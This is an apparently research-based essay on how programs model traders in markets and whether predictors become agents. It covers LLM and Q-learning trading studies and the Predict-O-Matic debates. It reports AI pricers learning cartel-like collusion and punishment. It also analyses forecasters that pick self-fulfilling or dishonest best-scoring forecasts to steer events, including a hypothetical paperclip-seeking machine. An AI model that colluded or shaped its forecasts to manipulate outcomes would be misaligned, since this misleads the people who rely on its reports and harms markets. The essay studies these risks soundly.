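In an order book, a program usually can't model each rival because the orders are anonymous, but it may be able to tell what type of trader sent an order. Mahfouz and colleagues tested this by replaying a day of real IBM orders from June 2019 in a simulator and adding about 1,570 artificial traders of four types. Market makers offered both to buy and to sell, "liquidity consumers" took existing offers, momentum traders followed recent price moves, and mean-reversion traders bet that those moves would reverse.

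The researchers trained a small neural network on orders labelled with the sender's type. Its inputs were the best prices in the book, the last five midpoints, a few measures of imbalance and the order itself. On orders that weren't in the training data, it identified the right type 88% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. It was worst at telling momentum traders from mean-reversion traders, which makes sense because it was given one order at a time, and a single purchase looks much the same from either type.

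The test used equal numbers of orders from each type, so the classifier's labels would be less reliable for a type that is rare in practice. Suppose one order in 20 comes from a market maker, and the classifier mislabels 12% of each type's orders, spread evenly across the three wrong labels. Out of 1,000 orders, it correctly labels 44 of the 50 from market makers, but also gives that label to 38 of the other 950. An order labelled "market maker" therefore has a 54% chance of coming from one.

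The network also needed labels, which the simulator could supply because the researchers had programmed the traders. Exchanges know who sent each order, and a bank that quotes prices to clients knows who is asking, but most traders have neither kind of information. A label such as "momentum trader" also just summarizes what someone does. It could help predict the morning buyer's next order, but you couldn't tell from it whether she was insuring a ferry.

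### Working backwards from orders to goals

Inverse reinforcement learning tries to find the goal behind a trader's actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a reward, and the program looks for the actions that earn the most of it. The inverse method starts with the actions and looks for a reward that would have made them the best choice.

A market maker might like money but dislike being stuck with contracts. Her reward might be the money she makes minus c dollars times the square of the number of lots she holds. When she holds 10 lots, she sells one at a loss of $1. The sale cuts the squared holding from 100 to 81, so it is worthwhile only if 19c is more than $1, or c is more than about 5.3 cents. When she holds 5 lots, she turns down the same deal. It would have cut the squared holding from 25 to 16, so 9c must be less than $1, and c less than about 11.1 cents.

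These two decisions imply a forecast for a situation nobody has seen. If she ever holds 20 lots, selling one will cut the squared holding by 39, which is worth at least $2.05 to her, so she should accept a $2 loss on that lot. A real application also has to account for how each trade affects later ones, so researchers describe the market as a set of states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of moving between states.

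According to Mahfouz and colleagues, Yang and colleagues applied the method to trades in an order book. They inferred rewards for the traders and grouped similar ones, which let them distinguish high-frequency, market-making and opportunistic strategies. Here a program attributes goals to traders. But telling strategies apart is a different task from forecasting the next order, and a reward can fit a trader's orders without being what she wants. The calculation above also assumes that the market maker is competent, which, as Armstrong and Mindermann showed, her orders alone can't prove.

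### A cartel without a plan

Some behaviour, such as maintaining a cartel, seems to require traders to understand one another. If the two engineers who receive the inspection results each ordered 530 contracts instead of the competitive 710, they would earn an eighth more, but either could then earn even more by ordering extra contracts. Economists therefore say that a cartel lasts only if its members expect the others to punish them for cheating.

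Programs called Q-learners can learn to do this with nothing but a table. A Q-learner that sets prices has a row for each combination of prices that it and its rival charged last time, and an entry in each row for every price it could charge now. The entry is an estimate of how much that price will earn, now and later. The program usually chooses the price with the highest entry, sometimes tries another at random, and updates the entry it used:

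new estimate = old estimate + α × (profit + γ × best estimate in the next row − old estimate)

Here α is the speed of learning and γ is how much the future counts. If α is 0.15, γ is zero and the old estimate is 40 cents, a profit of $1 raises the estimate to 49 cents. Nothing in the table represents what the rival wants or believes. The table resembles Block's table of conversations, except that the trader fills in the rows from experience.

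As Tran and Yu recount, Calvano and colleagues reported in 2020 that pairs of Q-learners can learn to keep prices above the competitive level and to punish price cuts. In 2025, Dou, Goldstein and Ji reported cartel-like results among Q-learners trading on private information. They traced some of these results to threats of punishment and others to a flaw in how the programs learn.

### The same market with one action changed

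High prices alone don't show that anyone would punish a price cut, because nobody cuts prices in a stable cartel. Tran and Yu therefore copied a running market, including the programs, their memories and all future random numbers. In the copy, they forced one program to deviate for a single period, by cutting its price or ordering more. They then let both markets continue and compared the rival's behavior in the two.

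Suppose both firms charge $1.81, and the deviator in the copy cuts its price to $1.63. If the rival charges $1.63 in the next period of the copy and $1.81 in the original, it has matched the full cut, which is a response of 1. A firm maximizing only its current profit would also lower its price, by between 0.29 and 0.44 of the cut, so only a response above this baseline suggests punishment. In the trading market, the baseline is zero.

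Q-learners that set prices responded to a rival's price cut with one 1.3 times as large, and the rival that cut first lost money. In a trading market, Q-learners ordered almost as little as a cartel would, but when one ordered more, the other didn't react, and the larger orders were profitable. With very little noise trading, the other did react, but too weakly to make ordering more unprofitable.

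The trading programs ordered so little because of the flaw that Dou and colleagues had described. In the bridge market, for example, suppose the news is worth 10 cents and each 100 contracts bought raises the price by half a cent. An order for 1,000 contracts then makes $50 on average, and an order for 500 makes $37.50. If noise traders happen to buy 1,000 contracts in the same period, the larger order makes nothing and the smaller one makes $12.50. A Q-learner that places the larger order in such a period lowers its estimate of that order's value and stops placing it. Since it updates its estimates only for the orders it places, it may not correct the error.

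Two further results support this explanation. A Q-learner with no rival also ordered too little, and the cartel-like trading disappeared when Tran and Yu had the programs update their estimates for every order they could have placed. Someone who saw only the small orders and concluded that each trader feared retaliation from the other would have predicted retaliation that did not occur.

### Two pairs with identical records

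Tran and Yu also trained small language models to set prices by reinforcement learning, mostly a version of Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters. The models learned different strategies depending on the rival they trained against. Those trained against copies of themselves charged a fixed amount above cost and ignored their rival. A second group faced a rival that always copied their last price, so a cut gained them customers for only one period, and they learned to keep prices high. A third group faced a rival that kept cheating by cutting its price, and they learned to match the cuts.

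The researchers then paired models from each of the last two groups with copies of themselves. Most pairs in both groups settled on a price of twice their cost, slightly above what a monopolist would charge, and earned about 1.5 times the competitive profit. But when the researchers forced a price cut of 10%, models trained against the copier didn't respond, so the cut was profitable. Models trained against the cheater matched the cut in full, and in the first run it lost money.

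A forecaster with every price these pairs had ever charged could not have told them apart, because neither pair had faced a price cut while charging those prices. Knowing how each model had been trained or running one experiment with a price cut would have helped. The difference also did not appear reliably, since the models trained against the cheater held a high price and made a 10% cut unprofitable in only four of nine training runs. Cuts of up to 5% were generally profitable even when the rival matched them.

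A price war, meaning one very low price right after a cut, would have stopped the cheater from cheating for ten periods and earned about 5% more overall than matching. None of the nine runs learned this. Each tried a price war only 5 to 23 times in roughly 40,000 replies to a cut, too rarely for the training to reinforce it. Q-learners, which try every price, learned the price war in 49 of 50 runs, but needed about 30 times as much experience.

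A program given the cheater's rule could have calculated the value of a war without fighting one. When Tran and Yu forced the small models to fight in one reply out of ten, the models learned to fight in all four runs, but mostly in situations like those where they had been forced to.

### Orders that barely change with the market

Most of the language models in the study received no training for the game. They read a description of a market like Kyle's, the last 30 periods of trading and their own notes, and then chose an order. The best order rises in proportion to noise trading, as the engineer's did when the television series began, so its elasticity (the percentage change in the order for each 1% change in noise) is 1. The seven models that answered without reasoning first placed orders with elasticities between 0.03 and 0.34.

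The table converts some of the results into bridge contracts, for a lone trader with news worth 10 cents. (The elasticities use all the noise levels tested, so they can differ from what the two columns imply.)

| Trader | Order if noise is 500 | Order if noise is 2,000 | Elasticity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best possible | 500 | 2,000 | 1.00 |
| Mistral-7B | 470 | 540 | 0.03 |
| Qwen3-32B | 780 | 830 | 0.08 |
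| OLMo-2-13B | 290 | 440 | 0.34 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, no reasoning | 300 | 330 | 0.06 |
| GPT-5.4-nano, reasoning | 480 | 1,880 | 0.99 |
| GPT-5.5, reasoning | 500 | 2,000 | 1.00 |

Assuming that these traders seek profit would lead a forecaster to make large errors. With noise of 1,000, Qwen3-32B orders 860 contracts, fairly close to the best order of 1,000. When noise doubles, it orders 830. A forecaster who expects the same order as before predicts 860 and is wrong by 30. A forecaster who works out the most profitable order predicts 2,000 and is wrong by 1,170, even though the prompt told the model to maximise its profit.

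Ignorance of the price impact doesn't fully explain this. When Tran and Yu told two of the models exactly how the market maker set the price, one model's elasticity rose only from 0.09 to 0.13 and the other's only from 0.15 to 0.21.

A fixed rule can also look like a conspiracy. Tran and Yu place each pair of traders on an index:

index = (competitive total − actual total)/(competitive total − cartel total)

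The index is 0 if the pair orders as much as competing traders would and 1 if it orders as little as a cartel. Suppose two programs always order 900 contracts each, or 1,800 together. If noise is 500, competing traders would order about 707 in total and a cartel 530, so the index is −6.2 and the programs look extremely competitive. If noise is 2,000, the totals are about 2,830 and 2,120, and the index rises to 1.5, above the cartel level, even though the programs' orders are the same. The index for a pair of Qwen3-8B models went from −5.1 to 1.4 in the same way.

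### Half as much, however many rivals

With reasoning on, GPT-5.4-nano adjusts well to noise but not to other informed traders. The next table shows each trader's order when noise is 2,000. It includes a level-1 trader, who expects every rival to order as if trading alone.

| Informed traders | Equilibrium | Level-1 trader | GPT-5.4-nano | GPT-5.5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One | 2,000 | 2,000 | 1,880 | 2,000 |
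| Two | 1,410 | 1,060 | 920 | 1,410 |
| Three | 1,150 | 0 | 910 | 1,140 |

The level-1 trader expects one rival to push the price halfway to the true value. That leaves half the profit margin, so she orders half as much as the rival. Two level-1 traders therefore together order exactly what a cartel would, but only because each expects the other to order twice as much as she does. If she has two rivals, she expects them to push the price all the way to the true value, so she orders nothing.

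GPT-5.4-nano's order with one rival is close to level 1, but it hardly changes when a second rival is added. Tran and Yu conclude that it follows a rule of trading about half as much whenever it has any rivals. Qwen3-8B without reasoning responds to the wording of its instructions. With noise at 1,000, telling it that others might know the value raised its orders by about 300 contracts, although an informed rival should lower them. Adding an informed rival while keeping that wording made no clear difference.

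GPT-5.5 orders almost exactly the equilibrium amount in every case. A trader who expected her rivals to be as capable as she is would do the same, so this is the study's best evidence that a language model takes rivals into account. It isn't proof, because a trader who only learned how the price responded to her orders might eventually reach the same numbers. The distinction hardly matters to a forecaster here, because she can predict GPT-5.5 well just by assuming it seeks profit, which doesn't work for Qwen3-32B.

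### What the traders write about each other

The trading models left notes for themselves, which might show whether they were thinking about rivals. Tran and Yu used another model, GPT-5.4-mini, to check 150 responses from each run for whether the trading models treated the other informed trader as a source of orders that would move the price, and whether they tried to infer that trader's orders or strategy.

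| Trader, with one rival | Rival as a source of orders | Infers the rival's orders or strategy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-8B, sees total orders only | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-8B, sees the rival's orders | 26% | 21% |
| Qwen3-8B with reasoning, sees total orders only | 15% | 19% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, sees total orders only | 15% | 4% |
| GPT-5.4-nano, sees the rival's orders | 30% | 7% |

Tran and Yu warn that these two labels are only indicative. In a sample that two people also labelled, the judging model identified just 37% of the cases they had marked as attempts to infer the rival's behaviour, so the right-hand column is probably too low. The model also counted too many cases of treating the rival as a source of orders. Notes don't prove what caused an order. The table also has no figures for GPT-5.5, the trader that adjusted best to its rivals.

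What the traders wrote often didn't match what they did. In the pricing game, open models mentioned price wars or retaliation in up to 16% of their responses, but none retaliated. When Qwen3-8B traders could message each other, most messages proposed acting together, yet no trader responded to a greedy order.

The exception was GPT-5.2 using a lot of reasoning, which wrote itself a plan to match price cuts and then matched them in full. Tran and Yu rebuilt one of its sessions with the same history and plan, but told the model to care only about the current period. It then followed the cuts by about 0.40, no more than a firm with no interest in the future would. So the written plan alone doesn't explain the model's behaviour, although this check covered only one session and four forced cuts.

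### Learning from an order that nobody placed

The informed traders in Kyle's market all know the same thing, but in the small prediction market of *Information Aggregation with AI Agents* (Galanis, 2026), each trader knows something different and has to infer the rest from prices. Three language models take turns trading a contract that pays £1 or nothing, depending on three yes-or-no facts, each equally likely to be true or false. An automatic market maker uses a proper scoring rule to adjust the price after every trade, so a trader that ignores later rounds does best by moving the price to its own estimate of the probability that the contract will pay.

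In the easiest version, the contract pays if at least two of the facts are true, and each trader knows one fact. The first knows that hers is true, so she moves the price to 75%. The second infers from this that her fact is true. His own is true as well, so he moves the price to 100%.

The medium and hard versions require all three facts to be true. In the medium version, the third trader knows her fact is false, so she can set the price to zero without considering the other traders. In the hard version, her fact is true, and she has to infer from the earlier prices whether the other two are true.

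The hardest version is based on a well-known puzzle about people who can see everyone's hat but their own. There are three facts, A, B and C. The first trader knows B and C, the second knows A and C, and the third knows A and B. The contract pays only if exactly two of the facts are true. All three are true, so the contract is worth nothing.

The first trader sees two true facts and can't tell whether A is true, so she sets the price at 50%. The others can infer from this that B and C aren't both false, because then she would have known that the contract was worthless. The second trader also sees two true facts and leaves the price at 50%. The third trader can work out whether C is true by considering what the second would have done if he had seen that C was false. He would have known from the first price that B was true, which would make exactly two true facts, and he would have moved the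 price to 100%. He didn't, so C is true, and the third trader should set the price to zero.

Galanis ran 1,772 of these markets in January 2026 with eight models: Claude Haiku 3.5 and 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and 3 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-5 mini, and the small open models gemma3:4b and qwen3:8b. The typical market gave the correct outcome a probability of nearly 100% in the easy and medium versions, 73% in the hard one and 50% in the hardest. In April he added 576 markets with GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The table shows the share of markets that ended within 10 percentage points of the truth. For January it includes only the four teams that scored highest on a general index of model ability.

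| Version | Best January teams | April teams |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Easy | 66.0% | 80.6% |
| Medium | 86.8% | 100% |
| Hard | 43.8% | 51.4% |
| Hardest | 22.2% | 16.7% |

The April models did better except in the hardest version, where two-thirds of their markets ended close to 50%. In that version, 30% of the markets across all the January teams had ended with the wrong answer priced as almost certain, compared with only 10% of the April markets. The April models made fewer severe mistakes there, but they didn't learn more from one another's trades.

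Galanis compares this limit with the two steps of reasoning that people seldom exceed in games like Nagel's. The traders may instead have doubted one another. Suppose the third trader thinks there is only a 50% chance that the second would have worked out what to do if C were false. His inaction is then weaker evidence that C is true. By Bayes' rule, the chance that C is true is 1/(1 + 0.5), or about 67%, so she should set the price at 33%. If she thinks he would never have worked it out, she should leave the price at 50%. Prices near 50% could therefore come from traders who can't follow the argument or from traders who doubt that their rivals can follow it.

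The models' comments suggest that at least some of them missed the argument. When Galanis asked them about the hat puzzle separately, they described it fairly accurately, but none seemed to recognise it in the market.

They also planned badly. In some markets the traders could post public comments, and they disclosed more of what they knew in rounds 3, 6 and 9, the three lengths a market could have. They did this even in round 6 of nine-round markets, when the trader concerned still had a turn to come and could lose by it. The first and second traders showed no clear increase in disclosure on their own last turns, when honesty would have cost them nothing. A forecaster could have predicted these disclosures better from the round number than from the traders' interests. (Only the third trader moves in those rounds, so her position might also explain the pattern.)

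### Traders who don't join bubbles

Language models can also be more rational than people. Henning and colleagues (2025) tested them in a type of laboratory market where human traders regularly produce bubbles. According to Galanis, the models priced the asset close to its true value. They could do this without modelling other traders, because the value can be calculated from the remaining dividends. A forecaster who relied on records of human traders would have expected a bubble. But Saxena and colleagues (2026), whom Galanis also cites, found that models behaved in more varied ways, sometimes producing bubbles, and that more advanced models exploited weaker ones.

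These findings apply to particular models, and newer ones may behave differently. The latest models that Galanis tested were available in April 2026. Tran and Yu's most recent trader was a version of GPT-5.5 from the same month, run with little reasoning. They didn't test other companies' leading models or traders with tools. A trader's owner can also change its behaviour from one day to the next. With noise at 2,000, GPT-5.4-nano orders 330 contracts without reasoning and 1,880 with it, and nobody could tell from its past orders that the owner was about to change the setting.

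## Does modelling agents make a predictor more of an agent?

The owners of those trading programs gave them a goal, either by rewarding profit in training or by asking for it in the prompt. A program that only publishes forecasts has no such goal. If it learns to model traders with goals, it might become more like them, or it might continue only to return probabilities.

### Four capacities

Suppose a popular website runs a program that, every Monday, publishes its estimate of the chance that the bridge contract will close above $0.60 on Friday. Four capacities could make the program more of an agent.

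| Capacity | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Representing another's goal | Predicts that the morning buyer will stop at 1,000 contracts |
| Representing its own effect on others | Predicts that a forecast of 90% would make readers buy |
| Choosing outputs by their consequences | Publishes 90% because of what readers will then do |
| Having a lasting goal | Accepts a bad forecast this week to make next month's forecasts easier |

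A predictor can have one of these without the next. A program trained on order records can represent the morning buyer's target without any data about the website. If it also learns that readers buy when the forecast is high, it can treat their buying as one more influence on Friday's price. To publish 90% because of what readers will do, it needs a rule that ranks forecasts by their results, and a rule based only on Friday's result gives no weight to next month.

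A program can choose actions by their consequences before it can model other agents' goals. Tran and Yu's Q-learners chose prices this way without representing their rivals' goals. Any trader that picks orders for the profit they bring already does the same, so modelling others only makes it better at it. It is harder to say whether modelling agents makes a program that only forecasts more of an agent.

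### Predicting by pretending

Simulation theory provides one argument that modelling agents makes a predictor more of an agent. The philosophers Jane Heal, in *Replication and Functionalism* (1986), and Alvin Goldman, in *Interpretation Psychologized* (1989), helped develop the theory. On this theory, people predict others by running their own decision-making on pretend inputs. To predict the ferry owner, a forecaster imagines owning a ferry that will lose its passengers, finds that she would buy bridge contracts, and attributes that decision to the owner instead of acting on it.

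A program could work the same way, using a planner that takes any goal and any set of prices and returns the best order. If someone enters the ferry owner's goal, the program predicts her order. If someone enters "make money for the website" and connects the output to an exchange, the same program is a trader. The forecaster therefore already contains much of what a trader needs, but somebody still has to choose a goal, keep it in place and connect the output.

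The theory also describes how someone who already makes decisions can reuse that ability to predict other people. It does not explain how predicting others could make someone an agent. Heal's own argument is mostly about thinking. Nobody has a general theory of which facts bear on which others, so anyone who wants to predict what the engineer will conclude from an inspection report has to think about the report. That requires some knowledge of bridges, but the predictor doesn't need to want to buy contracts.

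A forecaster can also predict traders without simulating them. A program can use a formula for the market maker's reward, including her dislike of holding contracts, to predict what she will do. The formula is a theory about her, and applying it doesn't require the program to make any decision of its own.

The philosopher Peter Carruthers suggests a different route from modelling others to modelling oneself. In *How We Know Our Own Minds* (2009), he argues that people learn what they themselves think by turning their ability to read other minds on themselves, using evidence such as their behaviour, circumstances and inner speech. If a program can infer traders' goals from their orders, and its data includes the website's forecasts and what followed them, it might interpret the website in the same way. It could learn that a forecast of 90% makes readers buy, which is the second capacity, but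 it could know this without choosing forecasts to make them buy.

Dennett imagined Martians who predict Wall Street from physics alone. He argued that beings who observe, theorise and communicate must treat themselves as intentional systems, even if they never treat people that way. This seems right about the Martians, who decide what to study and which predictions to make. A program that returns a number whenever it receives an order record doesn't make these decisions, so the argument applies only to forecasters that are already agents.

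### Many goals, none of them its own

In *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022), Jacob Andreas describes how a predictor could represent goals without adopting them. Language models learn to predict text written by people with different beliefs and aims. Inferring these from the first page of a text helps a model predict the second. A model could therefore continue one investor's letter urging people to buy and another's urging them to sell. If representing a goal meant adopting it, the model would have to adopt two opposite goals.

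Researchers later found some of the representations this account needs. In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others* (2024), Zhu, Zhang and Wang decoded the beliefs of different story characters from language models' internal activity. Changing that activity greatly changed the models' answers to theory-of-mind questions. The experiments were about beliefs in short stories, so they are only indirect evidence about goals in markets.

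How a predictor's outputs are used also matters. If a program predicts the morning buyer's next order very well and someone sends its predictions to an exchange as real orders, the program will buy contracts much as she would, and may even stop at 1,000. The model hasn't changed, but its outputs now have the same effects as her orders. Whether it counts as a goal-directed agent depends on whether it would keep serving her goal in circumstances missing from its data, such as a move to $0.50 contracts.

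### A market made of forecasters

Selection can also reward some forecasters over others, and in a market the selecting happens through money. Beygelzimer, Langford and Pennock (2012), in *Learning Performance of Prediction Markets with Kelly Bettors*, suppose that every trader follows the Kelly criterion, a rule for making wealth grow as fast as possible over many bets. If a trader thinks an event has probability p and the contract costs m, which is less than p, she stakes this fraction of her money:

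(p − m)/(1 − m)

Suppose two programs have $600 each. One thinks the bridge has an 80% chance of opening on time, and the other thinks 40%. At $0.60, the first stakes half its money, $300, on 500 contracts. The second stakes a third of its money, $200, on the other side of the same 500 contracts. Purchases and sales match, so $0.60 is the price. If the bridge opens on time, the programs end with $800 and $400. If it doesn't, they end with $300 and $900. In both cases,

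new wealth = old wealth × (probability given to what happened)/(price of what happened)

This is Bayes' rule with wealth in place of probability. Someone who initially thought the two programs equally likely to be right would, after the bridge opened on time, give the first a two-thirds chance and the second a one-third chance, which matches their shares of the money. The price is the average of the programs' beliefs, weighted by wealth, so it equals the forecast of a single Bayesian who is unsure which program to trust. If each program had the same belief about a second bridge as it had about the first, a contract on the second would cost about $0.67.

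Beygelzimer and colleagues simulated 100 of these traders over 150 rounds. The traders' beliefs never changed, yet the price followed the observed frequency of the event very closely. They also proved a bound on the market's total log loss, where the log loss of a forecast is −ln(p) if it gave probability p to what happened. If 100 traders start with equal wealth, the market's total log loss exceeds that of the best trader by at most ln(100), or about 4.6, however long the market runs.

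The traders in this model don't reason about one another. Storkey (2011) points out in *Machine Learning Markets* that traders in a wider class of such markets need no information about the others except prices. But somebody who wants to infer the traders' average belief from the price has to know what the traders want. Suppose two-thirds of a large group of equally wealthy traders think the chance is 50% and the rest think it is 98%. By Storkey's formulas, the price is $0.66 if they value each doubling of their wealth equally, as Kelly bettors do. If they only want as much money as possible on average and can't go into debt, it is $0.50. If their attitude to risk is such that the size of their bets doesn't depend on their wealth, it is about $0.79.

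A trader who holds a contract until it pays out may gain nothing by modelling other traders. The formula for her new wealth contains only her belief about the event and the public price, and her wealth grows fastest if her belief is correct. The bridge market therefore rewards whoever knows most about bridges. Modelling other traders helps if their orders reveal something about the bridge, if she plans to sell early, or if her own orders move the price. It is essential if the contract is about the traders themselves, such as one that pays out if another contract's price closes above $0.60. In that market, programs that predict traders well would accumulate money, even if nobody had set out to build such a program.

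Traders can also profit by influencing events. A contract that costs $0.02 pays 50 times its price if the event happens, while one that costs $0.90 pays only 1.1 times. Someone who could secretly delay the bridge would therefore gain most when everyone else was sure it would open on time.

### The Parable of Predict-O-Matic

In October 2019 Abram Demski, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, published *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic*, a story about a forecaster that influences events. A company is building a machine to predict everything from the weather to politics. An intern points out that its answers will change what people do. For example, if it predicts that stocks will rise, people will buy them and they will rise. Several answers might each come true, so the machine has to pick one somehow.

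The founder first suggests that the machine pick an answer at random. The intern wants it to pick the answer that leads to the best future, but the founder thinks nobody would trust a machine that steered events according to somebody's values. He decides the machine will give the answer with the smallest expected error. The intern begins to worry that this rule, though it sounds neutral, may lead to a terrible future if that future is the most predictable.

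Other characters doubt that the machine would work this way. An engineer explains that it only keeps probabilities for events and gives one of them as its answer, so it has no separate step for working out the answer's effects. A mathematician adds that a learning program might never settle on an answer that comes true, because its answers could cycle or wander for ever.

*Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* defines a self-fulfilling prophecy as a prediction that somehow makes itself true, and warns that a predictor that makes such predictions can look better than it is because of its past accuracy.

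### Two forecasts that both come true

The bridge website can face the same choice as the founder. Suppose many of its readers want to make quick money. If Monday's forecast is 70% or more, they buy, and the contract has a 90% chance of closing above $0.60 on Friday. If the forecast is lower, they stay away, and the chance is 50%. Forecasts of 50% and 90% would each be accurate if published.

If the forecast p is also the true chance, the expected squared error is

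p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p × (1 − p)

This is 0.25 for the 50% forecast and 0.09 for the 90% forecast. Both forecasts are honest, but the second scores better because it makes Friday more predictable. The forecast the program publishes depends on how it chooses between them.

| Rule for choosing | Forecast |
| --- | --- |
| Toss a coin | Either |
| Stay closest to last week's forecast, which was 50% | 50% |
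| Have the smallest expected error | 90% |
| Make the most money for an owner who has bet on a low price | 50% |

The program can use the same model of the readers in every row. The model shows which forecasts would come true, and the rule determines which forecast the program then chooses.

To see which of these rules makes the program goal-directed, suppose the readers become nervous, so that a forecast below 30% makes them sell and leaves only a 2% chance of a close above $0.60. A forecast of 2% now also comes true, with an expected squared error of about 0.02. The program that minimises error switches from 90% to 2%, and the one that serves the owner switches from 50% to 2%. The program that stays close to last week's forecast still publishes 50%. Someone who knows the goal of low error can predict the error-minimising program's switch, so attributing that goal to the program is useful,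 even though the switch doesn't help readers who own bridge contracts.

With the model of the readers, a program can find the 2% forecast without having published it. Without a model, it could still find the better of the first two forecasts by trying both. The squared error at 50% is 0.25 every week, while at 90% it is 0.01 in most weeks and 0.81 in the others. Over ten weeks, the average for 90% is lower unless the forecast misses at least three times, which has only a 7% chance. So choosing by consequences needs a score and some variety in what the program tries, but not a model of anybody. A model makes the program much faster and lets it cope with new readers.

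### When the best-scoring forecast is false

Economists and computer scientists call forecasts that affect their own outcomes performative predictions. A proper scoring rule rewards honesty only if the forecast doesn't affect the event. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, show that when it does, the forecast with the best expected score may not be honest.

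Suppose the chance is 50% when the website publishes 50%, and each 10 points added to the forecast adds 8 points to the chance. Only a 50% forecast matches the resulting chance, and its expected squared error is 0.25. If the website publishes 100%, the chance is 90% and the expected squared error is 0.10. A program chosen for its score would therefore publish 100% even though the chance is only 90%. Oesterheld and colleagues prove that cases like this exist for every strictly proper scoring rule (one under which only an honest forecast gets the best expected score when forecasts have no influence).

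Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2025) gives a medical example in which no forecast matches the chance of death that results from it. A hospital gives extra care to patients whose predicted chance of dying is over 70%. For one type of patient, the chance is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. The best-scoring forecast is exactly 70%, with an expected squared error of 0.13. At that forecast the hospital withholds the extra care, so these patients have a 90% chance of dying, whereas any higher forecast would have lowered it to 20%.

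### Does the machine need to know about itself?

In *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, John_Maxwell (2019) argued that the machine in Demski's story would not make self-fulfilling forecasts by default, and he called this default "dualist". The machine's picture of the world might include a device called Predict-O-Matic that is usually right, but the machine would treat it like any other object. Traditional theories of rational action similarly separate the agent from the world, as Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency*.

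Maxwell's example is a stock analyst who thinks Acme's shares are overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. Before publishing, the analyst realises that his readers would sell and bring the price down, so he looks for something to write that will still be true after they have read it. Maxwell argues that this search is an extra step that isn't part of a program that only turns data into forecasts.

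The researcher Evan Hubinger replied that training favours simple models. If the data forced the machine to learn how Predict-O-Matic works, it would hold the same information twice, once to make its forecasts and once to model Predict-O-Matic. Using one copy for both would be simpler, so training could lead the machine to treat Predict-O-Matic as itself. Maxwell answered that a file-compression program isn't unusually good at compressing its own source code merely because it runs that code.

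Lukas Finnveden, another commenter, traced much of the disagreement to how the machine learns. If it trains on a fixed set of past questions and outcomes, its forecasts can't affect the outcomes it is scored on, and it will probably be dualist. If it publishes forecasts, waits, and then changes according to its errors, training can favour forecasts that make themselves true. Training a bridge program only on prices from before the website existed would not favour 90%, but having it try different forecasts every Monday and keep what scored well would. Maxwell accepted this for systems that learn from reward, but said he had been thinking of ordinary training on past data.

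Hudson lists other ways a forecasting program could come to exploit its influence without anyone intending it. The program might search for the forecast with the best expected score. Its owners might copy the most successful of several programs, or competition might remove the others. A program trained only on past data might also behave differently once its forecasts could affect events.

Vanessa Kosoy described a machine that drifts towards self-fulfilling forecasts without representing its influence on the outcome or ranking its forecasts by score. It assumes that A has some fixed chance of happening each round, and predicts A or B at random in proportion to how often each has happened so far. A happens 99% of the time when the machine predicts A, and B always happens when it predicts B. The few failed predictions of A add to the count of B, so in the long run the machine almost always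 predicts B.

With these numbers, the share of A predictions falls roughly as the number of rounds to the power −0.01, so halving it takes about 10^30 times as many rounds. If predicting A made A happen only half the time, halving the share would take four times as many. This kind of drift matters when one forecast fulfils itself much more reliably than another.

A predictor can also become more accurate because people adapt to its predictions. In an experiment reported in *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (2026), 201 participants made the same kind of choice five times and learned after each round what an AI system had predicted. The system's accuracy rose from 50.7% to 59.2% because the participants changed their choices, while its way of making predictions stayed the same. An observer who saw only the rising accuracy might have concluded that the system was learning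 about the participants.

### Becoming what it predicts

Bunthut, the commenter who won Maxwell's prize, described a case that is harder to explain by an outside selection rule. Suppose the machine believes that "the metal box on the desk" always gives the self-fulfilling forecast that leads to the most paperclips, but doesn't know that it is the box. A woman asks how likely her digital records are to survive for 100 years. The machine reasons that the answer depends on how carefully she protects them, which depends on what the box tells her. It expects the box to give the lowest self-fulfilling forecast, because she would then keep more paper copies and need more paperclips. Since that forecast would come true, it is a correct answer, and the machine gives it.

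Nobody has rewarded the machine for paperclips, but it acts as if it wanted them because it predicts that the box will act that way, and each forecast then confirms the belief. Here a model of an agent does supply the choice as well as the means. This is the most direct route from modelling a goal to pursuing one. Carruthers's idea of mindreading turned on oneself suggests that it might begin when the machine misinterprets its own record.

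But this route only works if some process gives the machine the belief about the box, the machine considers how people will react to the box's answers, and the question has more than one self-fulfilling answer. If the records had a 60% chance of surviving regardless of the box's answer, the machine would answer 60% and paperclips would make no difference. A single forecast that did not fit the belief would also be evidence against it.

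In *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies Aren’t Always About Self-Awareness*, Maxwell came to accept that a machine could make self-fulfilling forecasts without any information about itself. It might have only the information that some other forecaster is nearly always right. It would then rule out any scenario in which that forecaster is wrong, and adjust the rest until the forecast and the event agreed. Two bridge websites that each treated the other as nearly always right could lead each other to a self-fulfilling forecast.

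### From one Friday to the next

A program that publishes 90% to make this Friday predictable still doesn't need a lasting goal. Suppose a worse forecast this week would add 0.05 to its squared error but attract followers who would reduce next week's error by 0.16. A program with a lasting goal of low error would publish the worse forecast.

Demski's essay *Partial Agency* explains why ordinary training doesn't favour making a worse forecast this week to make next week's question easier. Training that scores each forecast separately penalises whatever in the network caused this week's extra error. Next week's improvement strengthens whatever produced next week's forecast, which may be a different part of the network. Parts that didn't cause the extra error still benefit from the easier question, so they tend to grow stronger. Reinforcement learning can favour the trade-off because it takes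 into account how an action affects later rewards.

Demski allows for exceptions. The same part of a network might happen to make the sacrifice and exploit the result, or a network could develop a planner that coordinates the two. The owner could also create the incentive by accident. If she runs several programs, compares their total errors at the end of each year and copies the best one, she favours programs whose sacrifices pay off within the year, even if each program's own training does not reward such sacrifices. A trading account has a similar effect, because it adds this week's loss to next week's profit.

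### Taking away the incentive

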